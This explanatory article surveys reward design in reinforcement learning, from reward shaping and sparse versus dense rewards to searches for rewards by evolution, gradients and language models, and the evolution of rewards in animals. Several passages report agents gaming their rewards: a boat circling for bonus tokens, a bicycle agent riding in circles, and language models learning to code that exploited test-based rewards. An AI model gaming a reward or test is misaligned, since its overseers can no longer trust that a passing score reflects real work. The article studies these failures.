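If an added reward is not potential-based, an agent can learn to pursue it instead of the goal. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a target. They rewarded it for riding towards the target but did not penalise it for riding away. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

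A well-known example of a reward that failed to match its designer's goal is a boat-racing agent that OpenAI trained on the game CoastRunners. According to the website Brain Drip, the agent found that it earned more by circling to collect bonus tokens than by finishing the race. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* cites OpenAI's 2016 report as evidence that even a slight mismatch between a reward and its designer's goal can have severe consequences.

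Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same problem for a soccer robot that receives a reward for getting the ball as well as for scoring. If touching the ball earns a reward of 0.1 and a goal earns 1, fifty touches earn as much as five goals. The slides note that a designer could balance the reward sizes in a similar case, but that this is tricky in practice.

Designers usually find such faults by watching trained agents and then changing the reward. Sony's researchers first rewarded an agent in the racing game Gran Turismo for progress around the track. Mathewson reports that the agent learned to follow opponents that were fast enough instead of risking a collision by overtaking, so the researchers added a reward for passing. They said they spent a lot of time working out what to change.

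To reward its agents in the team game Dota 2, OpenAI combined many signals from the game. Expert players chose the initial weights for these signals, and the researchers later adjusted them a few times. Agents rewarded only for winning or losing also learned, but about ten times more slowly.

Even experienced designers have few general rules to follow. *E2E-Fly* (2026), which trains drones, lists many successful combinations of frequent and rare rewards but says there is no systematic guideline for designing them. Tuning by trial and error can also fit a reward to one learner, as Booth and colleagues found when they changed a Q-learner's discount factor.

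### Sparse and dense rewards in recent experiments

A reward for success alone is the closest common equivalent of a fitness-based reward, with fitness defined as completing the task. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, frequent (dense) designed rewards outperformed success rewards for some tasks and learners but not for others. Engineers often assume that dense rewards will do better. For example, *RDA* (2026), a study of automatic reward design, uses the success reward as a lower bound on performance and experts' dense rewards as a strong baseline.

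The clearest comparison comes from drone racing. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained drones in simulation with two kinds of reward. The dense one paid at every step for getting closer to the next gate. The sparse one paid for passing gates and completing laps, with extra for doing so ahead of an opponent. Drones trained alone had these results, each from 50 runs of three laps:

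| Track | Dense: lap time | Dense: success | Sparse: lap time | Sparse: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 4.76 s | 100% | 5.29 s | 100% |
| Simple, with obstacles | – | 0% | 5.72 s | 98% |
| Complex | 5.68 s | 98% | 6.42 s | 94% |
| Complex, with obstacles | – | 0% | 10.08 s | 0% |

The dense reward produced faster laps on open tracks but failed completely on tracks with obstacles. To get around an obstacle, a drone first had to move away from the next gate, which reduced its reward. It would have regained that reward after passing the obstacle, but a drone that had never got that far had only experienced the reduction.

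Sparse rewards did best when two drones trained against each other. These drones won 91.17% of their simulated races on average. Against drones trained alone with dense rewards, they won all 50 races on the simple open track and 42 of 50 on the complex one. Adding a dense reward for overtaking did not produce the same improvement. The sparse reward also transferred better to real drones, whose average speed differed from simulation by 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.76 for the dense reward, but the real tests had only three races per pairing. The sparse reward was partly hand-designed, since it included penalties for crashing and for abrupt commands, and the researchers chose the size of each term by experiment.

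Sparse rewards can work without an opponent if the learner already succeeds fairly often. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), 1,000 training steps with a success reward raised a model's score on mazes from 66.1% to 72.9%, but its score on FlowFree, a harder puzzle, only rose from 2.4% to 2.5%. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents that learned to align crystals reached the same final performance with either kind of reward, but learned more slowly with the sparse one.

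Task length matters too, because it is hard to identify which actions earned a reward that comes at the end of a long task. *ERA* (2025) found that dense rewards improved results by 16 and 12 percentage points on two sets of unfamiliar household tasks that required long plans. On shorter object-handling tasks, they raised success only from 41.7% to 43.8%. The researchers suggest that the agent could learn which actions led to success without dense rewards in tasks as short as four or five steps.

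The result can also depend on the model. *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) trained two language models to put shuffled text back in order. Rewarding only perfect answers worked about as well as giving partial credit for one model, but much worse for the other. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) calls the best reward density for long tasks an open question.

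Designers can also keep the true objective and add guidance to it. *DenseReward* (2026) trains robots with the original success reward plus a learned progress score, scaled down so that the total progress reward does not overwhelm the success reward. This method performed as well as or better than the success reward alone. Unlike potential-based shaping, it does not guarantee that adding the score leaves the best policy unchanged.

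### When the fitness function is wrong

A designer can make one mistake in turning a goal into a fitness function and another in turning the fitness function into a reward. A fitness-based reward prevents only the second mistake. Its total over every life h equals the fitness F(h), so any error in the fitness function carries over to the reward, including high scores for lives that score well for the wrong reason.

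The boat race shows that a fitness-based reward gives little protection. If the designer had defined fitness as points scored, the circling boat would have been the fittest, and the reward would have taught the agent to circle. Defining fitness as finishing first would have ruled that out, but the agent might then have learned much more slowly.

Singh and colleagues could reasonably use meals as a stand-in for reproduction because their agents cannot breed. If the agents could breed, rewarding them only for meals would give them no incentive to stop eating and raise young.

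Counting births brings the measure closer to biological fitness, but an agent can exploit that as well. Suppose one parent has six young and abandons them, and all six die, while another has three and raises them all. A count of births ranks the first parent higher. Counting survivors corrects the ranking, and counting grandchildren would also show whether the young were healthy enough to breed. But each correction delays the reward and makes it harder to measure, so a more faithful fitness function often provides a less useful signal.

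Abrantes and colleagues had to choose what to count when they scored families for CMA-ES, and they changed the score partway through because early agents could not survive for long. Families that scored well died out among stronger rivals, so the scores had depended on a family's rivals as well as on what the researchers counted.

Rare rewards can also be exploited. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that language models learning to write code ended up exploiting a reward given only for passing every test about as much as one that gave partial credit.

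A fitness-based reward makes errors easier to look for, since the designer has one function to check instead of several terms that may interact. But searching for a better reward cannot correct a mistake in that function, because the search scores every candidate with it. If the fitness function has a loophole, the search will favour rewards that help agents find it faster.

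## How are rewards found that serve fitness better than fitness itself?

A designer can let the agent learn from a different reward and use fitness only to score finished lifetimes. Singh and colleagues found their best rewards for the Boxes world this way, testing nearly every candidate on a grid of preset values. The search took at least an estimated 108 billion simulated steps, which would take 30 hours at a million steps per second.

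The search was feasible only because the reward depended on seven situations, with fewer than five possible values for each on average. If one more yes-or-no variable doubled the number of situations, the number of candidates would rise from 54,000 to 54,000², or about 2.9 billion. Later methods avoid trying every combination.

### Evolving reward programs

Genetic programming replaces the grid with a population of short programs. The designer scores every program, then builds the next generation by altering and recombining the better ones. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) applied this method to the world with food and water in separate corners. Each program calculated a reward from the agent's situation and was scored by the average lifetime fitness of agents that learned from that reward. The programming system, PushGP, can in principle express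 any computable function.

With hunger and thirst as inputs, evolution found a better reward than the exhaustive search had, because it could use values between the grid points. Niekum then added the agent's two coordinates as inputs, which made the space of programs much larger. This search was behind the earlier one for about ten generations but ended with a slightly better reward. Adding two or four inputs of random numbers slowed progress a little. A grid search would have needed many times more candidates for each useless input.

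### Following the gradient of fitness

An evolutionary search uses only each candidate's fitness score, while a gradient also shows which way to change each reward value. *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization* (Dabney and Barto, 2010) calculates such a gradient from one life at a time. The agent picks actions at random but favours those with higher values, so a small change in reward causes a small change in behaviour. The reward affects the table of action values, the table affects the probability of each action, and the actions affect fitness. The method applies the chain rule from the last step of life back to the first to combine these effects into one number for each reward value.

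In the Boxes world, one search started from a random reward function and improved it over 30 lifetimes, or 300,000 steps, about 1/360,000 of the number estimated for the exhaustive search. In tests on 30 sampled environments, the resulting reward had a total fitness of 13,833, compared with 13,374 for the best reward from the exhaustive search and 11,847 for a simple reward based on fitness.

The new reward beat the exhaustive search by only 3%. Agents using it learned very quickly in some environments and failed to learn in others. Total fitness can still be high in this case, because learning early in some environments can make up for failure in others.

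A life without any fitness gives no gradient. Such lives were common in the food-and-water world, so Dabney and Barto made small random changes to the reward after each one. The search took more than 100 rounds but finished in minutes, and its reward was almost as good as the best one found by exhaustive search. They also warn that the search can stop at a reward that no small change improves, even though a better one exists.

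### Changing the reward during a life

*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) moved the search for a reward function into a single agent's lifetime. The agent plans a few steps ahead with a model of the world, and its planner uses a fixed procedure to turn the reward function into behaviour. The reward's parameters are therefore indirectly parameters of the agent's policy, so existing methods for improving policies can adjust them.

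The planner gives each action a score Q(a). The agent then takes action a with probability

μ(a) = e^(τQ(a)) / sum over all actions b of e^(τQ(b))

where a larger τ makes it favour the best score more strongly. After every step, it updates two lists of numbers:

new z = β · z + ∇μ(a) / μ(a)

new θ = θ + α · (r · new z − λθ)

θ holds the reward's parameters, and r is the designer's own reward, such as 1 for eating a worm. The fraction measures how a change in each parameter would have changed the probability of the action just taken. The list z is a fading record of these effects, with β between 0 and 1. When the agent eats a worm, the update moves each parameter in the direction that would have made the agent's recent actions more likely. The step size is α, and λ keeps the parameters from growing without limit.

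Sorg and colleagues prove that with a fixed model and suitable step sizes, the parameters settle down, usually at a local optimum. They also prove that a flexible enough reward can make up for any error in the model. Suppose the agent would behave well if its planner gave action a the score C(o, a) after observation o. The designer can set the reward to

R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ · sum over o′ of T(o′ | o, a) · max C(o′, b)

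where T is the agent's model, however wrong. A planner with unlimited depth adds the subtracted term back, which leaves exactly C(o, a).

In a test of the method on the grid with three corridors, with the worm visible, an agent that planned six steps ahead gained nothing from changing its reward, because food was never farther away than that. At every shallower planning depth, agents that started with fitness as their reward and then adjusted it did better than agents that kept it. When the adjusting agents had a separate reward for every observation and action, they all approached optimal behaviour within 5,000 steps. In another test, where the agents' map left out the walls between the corridors, they took more than ten times as long to learn, and longest when they planned furthest ahead, but eventually also reached optimal behaviour.

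The agent needs no earlier lifetimes for this search, but the experimenters needed them to choose α and β, trying many values for each planning depth. The agent also has to receive the designer's reward during its lifetime, so the search can't use fitness functions that score only complete lives.

### A reward that depends on the whole life so far

Zheng and colleagues, in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, used gradients to train a much more complex reward function. Their reward function is a recurrent neural network, which updates an internal memory as it processes a sequence. Its input is the lifetime history, including states, actions, task rewards and the ends of episodes, and its output is one reward per step. It can therefore pay for visiting a place once and stop paying for it later. The lifetime return from the task reward serves as fitness. Training works as follows:

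1. Draw a task at random and give the agent a new policy with random weights.
2. Let the agent act for a few steps, with rewards from the network.
3. Update the agent's policy to increase the return from these rewards within the episode.
4. After five such updates, work out how a small change in the network's weights would have changed the agent's policy, and so its lifetime return. Change the weights to increase that return.
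5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the life ends, then start again with a new agent and task but the same reward network.

The calculation in step 4 is a *meta-gradient*, a gradient that passes through the agent's own learning. With θ for the policy's weights and η for the reward network's, it is

𝔼[ G · ∇θ log π(a | s) · ∇η θ ]

G is the lifetime return from that point on. The second factor measures how the policy's weights affect the probability of the action taken, and the third measures how the reward network's weights affected the policy's weights.

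Tracing this effect through thousands of policy updates would take too much computation, which is why Zheng and colleagues stop after five. In one task, those five updates cover 40 steps of a life that can last 20,000. To account for the rest, they train a second recurrent network, the *lifetime value function* V, to predict the return from the remainder of the life:

G ≈ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV

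Without V, a reward that led an agent to explore would get no credit for what the agent gained from it many episodes later.

They used four small grid worlds:

| Task | Episodes per life | What the agent faces | Behaviour with the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | 200 | An invisible goal that stays in one place for life | Visits new places until it finds the goal, then keeps returning to it |
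| Random ABC | 50 | Three objects, two of them with uncertain values | Tries A and C, then keeps choosing the better one |
| Key-Box | 5,000 | Boxes with uncertain values that open only with a key | Collects the key, then explores almost optimally |
| Non-stationary ABC | 1,000 | A and C swap values every 250 episodes | Recovers quickly after each swap |

In the last task, the network began to give negative rewards for the current best choice a few episodes before each swap. This made the agent's behaviour more random, so it could switch choices sooner.

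For comparison, other agents learned from the task reward alone, with either the episode return or the lifetime return as their objective. Two more received the task reward plus an exploration bonus, one based on rarely visited states and the other on curiosity. The learned reward did better than these alternatives. In Key-Box, agents with only the task reward never learned to open a box. But none of these agents started with anything learned from earlier lives, while the reward network had trained on 64 lives at a time for 200,000 updates.

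Zheng and colleagues also retrained the reward network with the episode return as its objective, which made results worse in every task except Empty Rooms. Under that objective, an episode spent finding out that an object in Random ABC is bad counts only as a failure. Removing the reward network's access to the history also made results much worse, because the network could no longer distinguish a first visit from a tenth.

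Two other methods carry knowledge between lifetimes by transferring a policy instead of a reward. MAML finds starting weights that adapt quickly to a new task, and RL² trains a recurrent policy over whole lifetimes. Agents with the learned reward did better than MAML agents. RL² agents did better still, mainly because they could already move around, but agents with the learned reward eventually reached a similar level.

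The learned reward had the advantage when the agent changed. In Random ABC, the researchers reversed the movement actions, so that "left" moved the agent right. The reward learned before this change still trained new agents well, whereas policies from RL² and MAML did poorly. It also worked for agents with four extra diagonal moves and for Q-learning agents, although the researchers had trained it with a different learning method. The reward depends on where the agent ends up, so it still applies when the way to get there changes. The objects and their range of values stayed the same in all these tests.

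### Language models as reward designers

Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write reward functions as code. In an early method, Eureka, a model writes a batch of reward programs, and the system trains an agent on each. The model then revises the best program using its score and training records. Unlike random mutation, this search can use the model's programming skill and general knowledge about movement.

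*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) organises the search as a tree. Each node holds a reward program, a short explanation of it, its score and its training record. The system picks a node by balancing high scores against the need to explore less-visited branches, and the language model writes new programs from that node. The system may ask the model to change the program's structure, adjust its weights, combine it with other high scorers, learn from earlier programs on the same branch, or try something very different.

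A measure of task performance takes the place of fitness. The researchers tested 17 simulated robot tasks, seven from a collection called IsaacGym and ten two-handed tasks from Bi-DexHands. One comparison uses the performance measure itself as the reward, which makes it close to a test of fitness-based reward. Some of the IsaacGym results, with GPT-4o as the designer, were:

| Task | Performance measure | Measure as reward | Expert's reward | RF-Agent's reward |
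|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward progress | 0.14 | 6.75 | 7.10 |
| Humanoid | Forward progress | 3.01 | 5.89 | 6.37 |
| FrankaCabinet | Whether the door is open | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| ShadowHand | Successful turns of an object in a row | 0.04 | 8.56 | 14.09 |

Rare feedback cannot fully explain the low score on Ant, because forward progress gives a reward at every step. An added reward can also guide posture and balance, which forward progress measures only indirectly.

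RF-Agent averaged 2.68 on a scale where using the performance measure as the reward scores 0 and the expert's reward scores 1. The FrankaCabinet task accounts for more than half of the total score across tasks, because the expert's reward barely worked there. The average without that task is 1.34.

A language model might reproduce published reward functions for familiar tasks. To check this, Gao and colleagues made up two new tasks for the Ant robot, lying on its back and running to a checkpoint and returning. Rewards found by search scored 0.73 and 0.82 on these tasks, while using success alone as the reward scored 0.12 and 0.05. Memorized code is therefore unlikely to explain all of the gain.

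In *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), one language model writes reward programs under three sets of instructions. The Explorer writes unusual rewards, the Guardian makes careful adjustments to the best one, and the Evolver combines two good ones. All three draw on the five best programs so far. The system writes 16 programs in each of five rounds. The Explorer writes most of the second round's programs and none of the last round's.

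The task's performance measure again serves as fitness, and the search uses it only to choose between rewards. Across six IsaacGym tasks, R2E averaged 2.49 on the same kind of scale, against 2.15 for RF-Agent and 1.46 for Eureka. FrankaCabinet inflates the average here too, and without it R2E scores 1.36 and RF-Agent 1.26. R2E also had the highest average success rate on each of eight Bi-DexHands tasks.

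Chang and colleagues also varied the size of the search. These are results for Ant and for Pen, a two-handed task scored by success rate:

| Rounds × programs per round | Total programs | Ant | Pen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 16 | 16 | 4.83 | 39% |
| 5 × 8 | 40 | 6.57 | 75% |
| 3 × 16 | 48 | 5.76 | 65% |
| 5 × 16 | 80 | 7.26 | 90% |
| 7 × 16 | 112 | 7.68 | 92% |
| 5 × 24 | 120 | 7.98 | 95% |

Forty programs over five rounds did better than 48 over three, so both the number of attempts and the chances to revise them seem to matter. Beyond 80 programs, the gains were smaller. Going from five rounds to seven took 40% more training but raised the Ant score by only 6%.

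### Evolving rewards without an outside fitness function

*Habitats*, from November 2026, removes the outside measure. Its system trains one policy for each reward program, then scores every policy under every reward in the population. A reward survives if its own policy scores higher on it than all the others do, and also beats random action. Here is an invented example in which random action scores 0 under every reward:

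| | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on A | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Policy trained on B | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Policy trained on C | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Rewards A and B survive. Reward C does not, because the policy trained on A scores 6 on C, while the policy trained on C scores only 5. One language model, the Planner, uses these scores to propose new directions, and another, the Mutator, writes the code.

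The researchers tested the system in a card-handling world and on three simulated bodies, Cart-Pole, Hopper and Cheetah. They discarded the tasks' usual rewards, and one Cheetah policy learned to gallop backwards. They also compared the system with a version that had no Planner, and measured how differently the final policies scored across the population's rewards. On a scale from 0 to 1, this diversity averaged 0.38 with the Planner and 0.22 without it. A second measure, how well policies did on their own rewards relative to the rest of the population, was 0.85 with the Planner and 0.82 without.

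The survival rule does not measure whether a behaviour is useful, so a reward for endlessly drawing and discarding cards could survive as long as its own policy did this best. Both scores are also relative to rewards that the system invented, so they could be high in a population of pointless goals. Simulations in which agents breed and die also have no written fitness function, but a reward persists there only if its carriers reproduce. In *Habitats*, the main outside influence is the instruction to the language models to produce simple and interesting objectives.

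The researchers ran one external test, on ten card tasks they had fixed before evolution began. They took 15 surviving policies and trained a controller to switch between them. After 10,000 episodes, the controller won 62% of comparisons with policies trained from scratch on each task for 20,000 episodes. A controller using policies from the version without the Planner won 53%. The evolved behaviours were therefore useful for some other goals, but the test played no part in selecting them, and its episode counts leave out the computation used for evolution.

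### Search costs and overfitting

These searches differ greatly in how much simulated experience they need:

| Search | Amount of searching | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, Boxes | 54,000 candidates | 108 billion |
| Dabney and Barto, Boxes | 30 lifetimes | 300,000 |
| Zheng and colleagues, Empty Rooms | 200,000 updates | 500 million |
| Gao and colleagues, one Bi-DexHands task | 512 programs | 51 billion |

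The third estimate assumes that each update uses five new stretches of eight steps from each of 64 lives, and the last assumes 100 million training steps per program. All four estimates leave out tuning the methods. Language models have greatly reduced the number of candidates, but training a robot hand takes so long that the total is still about half that of the exhaustive search. Writing the programs takes far fewer resources than training. For Ant, using a smaller language model cost about $0.32. An average IsaacGym search took nine hours on a server with four graphics cards, and a Bi-DexHands search took 40 hours.

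The search for a reward uses many training runs, but the agent rewarded with the performance measure gets only one. A fairer test would give that agent as much training as the whole search, although it might still learn little if it almost never succeeds. The search is easier to justify if many agents will use the reward, as in the transfer tests by Zheng and colleagues.

A search can also pick a reward that scored well by luck, or one that suits only the training environments. Gao et al. and Chang et al. both reduce the effect of luck by retraining agents with the winning reward on five random seeds. But the agents are retrained on the same task that the search used, so the results do not show whether the reward would work elsewhere.

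In Empty Rooms, the reward network of Zheng and colleagues learned to fit a world with only one goal. If there were a second, better goal, the network would probably discourage the agent from looking for it. Similarly, the signal it learned to give before each swap of values could do harm if the swaps came at irregular times. The reward Metoyer found by search failed in a similar way when the agent gained an action that was not included in the search.

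Results vary between studies even on the same task. RF-Agent's reward scored 14.09 on ShadowHand in its own paper, but 7.97 when Chang and colleagues ran the method with a different language model. The expert's reward also scored lower in their tests, 6.94 instead of 8.56, so part of the difference comes from the training setup. But RF-Agent's lead over the expert's reward also shrank, from 65% to 15%.

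## Why did natural selection not make fitness the reward?

Animals find food, sex, play and safety rewarding, although natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. This is partly because an animal can taste sugar and feel a burn but has no sense organ for fitness. Batali and Grundy (1996) point out in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that pleasure and pain are not features of the physical world either. At least one of an animal's evaluations of what helps it reproduce must be innate, because learning itself needs an evaluation to guide it.

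An innate reward for descendants would give an animal little to learn from, since many are born late in its life or after its death. Even a reward for surviving offspring would be rare. Bailey (2024), in *Continuously Evolving Rewards in an Open-Ended Environment*, notes that an animal would have to perform many unrewarded actions, possibly several times over, before it received this reward, and would be unlikely to do so by chance.

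Births are also noisy evidence. In humans, a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time. If a certain food raised that to 3%, a person who ate it would have only about a 59% chance of having more births over 100 encounters than a person who didn't. The economist Arthur Robson argued in 2001 that this small-sample problem favours built-in rewards for things such as nutrients, which an animal comes across every day.

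### Why a liking for food can beat a liking for descendants

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people care about anything except descendants. Utility, whose expected value a person tries to maximise, corresponds to reward here. They conclude that getting utility only from descendants would be best for someone who fully understood the causes and probabilities in the world, but that anyone with less understanding can do better by also getting some utility from acts such as eating and sex.

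In their model, an agent accepts or rejects an option, such as a meal that is risky to get. Success means living long enough to reproduce. Its probability is p if the agent eats and q if it does not, and the agent has imperfect signals of both. The agent gets a utility of 1 for success, 0 for failure and y for the act of eating. If δ is its estimate of p − q, it eats when

y + δ > 0

The best rule for fitness is to eat whenever the true p − q is positive. In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent always knows it. The value of q is always 1/3, but the agent's signal of q is a random number between 0 and 1, which it takes at face value. The chances of success work out as follows, with a second agent that knows q for comparison:

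| | Utility for success only (y = 0) | Added utility for eating (y = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent knows q | 55.6% | 50.0% |
| Agent has a useless signal of q | 50.0% | 52.5% |

The agent that knows q does best by eating whenever p is above 1/3. If it also likes food for its own sake, it eats every time and succeeds less often. The misinformed agent turns down too many meals because its signal usually makes going hungry look safer than it is, and liking food corrects part of that error.

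Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best y satisfies

𝔼[p − q | δ = −y] = 0

An agent with this utility is undecided when δ = −y, and the equation requires eating and not eating to be equally good on average in those cases. In the example, the average true difference when δ = t is 1/6 + t/2, which is 0 at t = −1/3, so the best y is 1/3. The utility of an act therefore corrects the agent's error in close decisions rather than measuring how valuable the act is. For example, an animal that likes sex and knows which behaviour leads to it needs no separate liking for courtship.

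The result depends on the agent using one rule to turn all its signals into estimates. If natural selection could give the agent accurate beliefs in every situation, the best y would be 0. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that tastes evolve much more easily than beliefs. Small mutations can slightly raise or lower an animal's taste for carrots, and selection will keep whichever taste works. Inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would require a far more complicated brain.

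Simulations by Batali and Grundy also suggest that an evaluation can be useful without being exact. Their agents lived in small worlds with 16 states, and some populations evolved fairly accurate evaluations of how actions affected fitness. These evaluations were systematically distorted, often in ways that improved the agents' behaviour.

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, start from a division of information like the one in the foraging world: selection builds in constant facts, such as the value of fatty food, and the individual finds out where the food is today. They prove that, under certain conditions, the individual will make the best use of both kinds of information if

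utility = offspring + a term that depends on the action and the constant facts

For example, mates with compatible immune systems appear to smell good to each other. The smell helps people choose such mates even if they know nothing about immunity.

Both models keep reproductive success in the agent's utility and assume the agent can estimate its chances of reproducing successfully. An animal that cannot connect mating with a birth months later would have to rely only on rewards for acts such as mating.

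Innate fear is especially useful against deadly dangers, because an animal cannot learn from its own death. Samuelson and Swinkels compare a swamp full of poisonous snakes with a poisonous mushroom. Each crossing of the swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite, and on all other crossings the traveller notices nothing. Someone who crosses 1,000 times has a 63% chance of dying. The mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 people who eat it and makes the rest ill. Eating the mushroom once is more dangerous than crossing the swamp once, but nearly everyone who eats it survives and learns to avoid it. This may be why many people fear snakes but few fear mushrooms.

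### Rewards that evolve through birth and death

Batali and Grundy chose a fitness function for their agents, as Singh and colleagues did. In simulations without a chosen fitness function, agents inherit their parents' reward functions with random changes, and selection occurs through births and deaths.

Ackley and Littman tested their 1991 algorithm, in which agents inherit an evaluation network, in an early simulation of this kind. The agents lived among plants, carnivores, walls and trees that gave shelter, and learned to repeat an action if the network rated the new situation above the previous one. Batali and Grundy note that the network received the agent's health and energy as inputs. Those two quantities determined which agents died and which bred, so the network only had to evolve to give higher ratings when both were high.

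The original study reported no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the simulation for *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and ran 4,000 trials of up to 2,000 steps for each kind of agent. Populations with both learning and evolution lasted 1,075 steps on average, compared with 1,015 for learning alone, 837 for evolution alone and 864 for random movement. Evolution added a little to learning and did not help on its own, but 2,000 steps may be too few for selection to have much effect.

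Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, ran a much longer simulation with a simpler reward function:

reward = w_food · (food items eaten) + 0.01 · w_act · (force of movement)

An agent gains one unit of energy from each food item and uses 0.002 to 0.003 units per step. Its risk of death rises with age and hunger, and its chance of having a child rises with its energy. A child takes 40% of its parent's energy and inherits both weights, w_food and w_act, with a random change to each. The child starts with a random policy, so it has to learn all its behaviour.

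The weights started near 0, and the simulation ran for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, with five random seeds. The food weight became positive for almost all agents in every run. The movement weight became slightly negative in three runs but strongly positive in two, even though moving uses energy. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that a reward for movement helps newborns explore before they have found any food, much as exploration bonuses helped other bounded agents. When the food supply kept moving around the map, the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs. In a smaller world where food was plentiful, selection was weak and neither weight changed much.

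In another version, some of the food was poisonous and cost agents energy when they ate it. The reward for eating poison still became positive in most runs. The agents survived because their reward for normal food was larger. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that selection keeps the most important reward stable, while less important ones can drift in either direction. An evolved reward may therefore be useless or even slightly harmful to the animal that has it.

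### The evolution of fear

A later study, Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, revised in 2026, adds predators whose rewards also evolve. Both species use the same reward formula:

reward = w_eat · n + 0.01 · w_act · |f|/F + 0.1 · w_prey · c_prey + 0.1 · w_pred · c_pred

Here n is the number of food items or prey eaten on that step, and |f|/F is the force of movement as a share of its maximum. The last two terms depend on the closeness of the nearest visible prey and predator, which ranges from 0 (none in view) to 1 (contact). A negative w_pred represents fear in a prey animal. If w_pred is −20, a predator at a closeness of 0.5 reduces the animal's reward by 1 unit per step. If w_eat is 10, ten such steps cancel the reward for one food item.

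Prey gain one unit of energy per food item. Predators gain 60% of the energy of the prey they catch, usually 6 to 10 units. Both species use energy at every step, and more when they move. An agent dies if its energy falls below zero, and its risk of dying otherwise rises with age and hunger. Prey need roughly 20 to 30 units of energy to reproduce, and predators need 240 to 260. Children again inherit the weights, with mutations, but none of their parent's learned behaviour.

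Each run began with 150 prey, 10 predators and weights close to 0, and lasted 10.24 million steps. This was enough for 473 to 501 generations of prey and 47 to 59 of predators. Kanagawa and Doya ran each setting with five random seeds, and used extra seeds where a species died out.

Under the standard settings, most prey evolved to fear predators in three of the five runs. In the other two, most prey evolved a positive reward for seeing predators and a strong positive reward for seeing other prey. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups had made individual fear less necessary.

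In one run, the prey split into two lineages after about five million steps. Prey in one lineage mostly had a positive reward for seeing predators and lived in larger groups. Prey in the other were more solitary and turned away more strongly when a predator was near. This second lineage overtook the first between eight and nine million steps. Both kinds of prey also coexisted in the other runs. Two different reward functions can therefore support two ways of life in the same world, but the comparison doesn't measure how much protection the groups gave.

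When Kanagawa and Doya gave the predators larger mouths, which made them better hunters, prey evolved stronger fear and a stronger attraction to each other. Many of the large-mouthed predators evolved a negative reward for eating. The researchers suggest that this restraint may have kept predators from wiping out their food supply. In one run, predators with high rewards for eating and for seeing prey died out after the number of prey suddenly fell.

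Fear of fixed dangers did not evolve. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the predators with pitfalls that took 10 units of energy from any agent that hit one. Two of the seven populations died out, and in the other five the reward for seeing a pitfall became positive. Food tended to build up around the pitfalls, so agents that went near them could gather enough energy to breed. Many died there, but some survived three or four collisions.

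Unlike the mushroom eater, these agents could not learn caution from their injuries, because the reward function had no term for lost energy. The predators may also have caused fear for reasons other than their movement, since the pitfalls were less deadly, never increased in number, and had food around them.

### When a proxy reward goes out of date

A proxy reward works only as long as it correlates with fitness. In Samuelson and Swinkels's example, an appetite that helped people put on 20 pounds of fat before winter was useful when famine was a greater threat than it is for many people now. Birth rates fell as incomes rose, which Rayo and Robson take as evidence that people will give up expected offspring for other things they value.

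Bailey studied this problem in a simulated population of animals called Ents. All Ents learn one shared policy from a reward with weights for eating (0.3), having offspring (1), pain (−1), collecting a coin (0.3) and transfers of three other goods (0.1 each). Coins are useless, and collecting them takes time and energy. When the Ents could no longer learn, their populations survived a steady supply of up to 30 coins every ten seconds but always died out at 50 or more.

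Bailey then increased the supply gradually. Populations that kept learning lasted about 50% longer than those that did not, but also died out. Their reward already included offspring, but four coins gave a reward of 1.2, more than a birth did. Ents that collected fewer coins and lived to have more offspring could have received more total reward, but the populations collapsed before learning to do so.

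Bailey's remedy, RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation), lets mothers change the weights they pass on:

1. Each Ent inherits its mother's weights and a record of how much reward of each kind to expect by a given age.
2. When it becomes a mother, it compares the reward it has received with that record.
3. If it has received more of one kind than expected, it passes on a slightly higher weight and expectation for that kind. If it has received less, it passes on lower ones.
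4. The population keeps learning, now with the changed rewards.

The weight for pain stays fixed. These steps do not test whether coins are good for an Ent. A mother that collects unusually many coins passes on a stronger reward for them. But these mothers had fewer offspring on average, so the average weight for coins fell towards zero. Populations with RULE survived a supply of more than 250 coins every ten seconds. They still picked up coins nearby but no longer left food or mates to get them.

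When Bailey turned the coins into "vitamins" that gave energy and made reproduction more likely, the coins' reward weight rose to its maximum of 1 and the weight for eating fell. When the coins became poisonous, their weight dropped almost to zero. In another test, the Ents had never seen coins and started with a coin weight close to zero. It stayed there for ordinary coins but rose to 1 for vitamins. RULE can only adjust rewards that the function already includes, so a designer has to provide a term in advance for anything new.

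When the Ents' bodies could evolve as well, the population grew if the coin supply rose slowly but died out if it rose faster. Bailey reports only about a dozen runs for the six combinations of learning, evolution and RULE, so chance may explain the difference. RULE works faster than genetic evolution because mothers pass on changes based on their own experience, which makes it more like cultural than genetic inheritance.

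### Does evolution resemble AI training?

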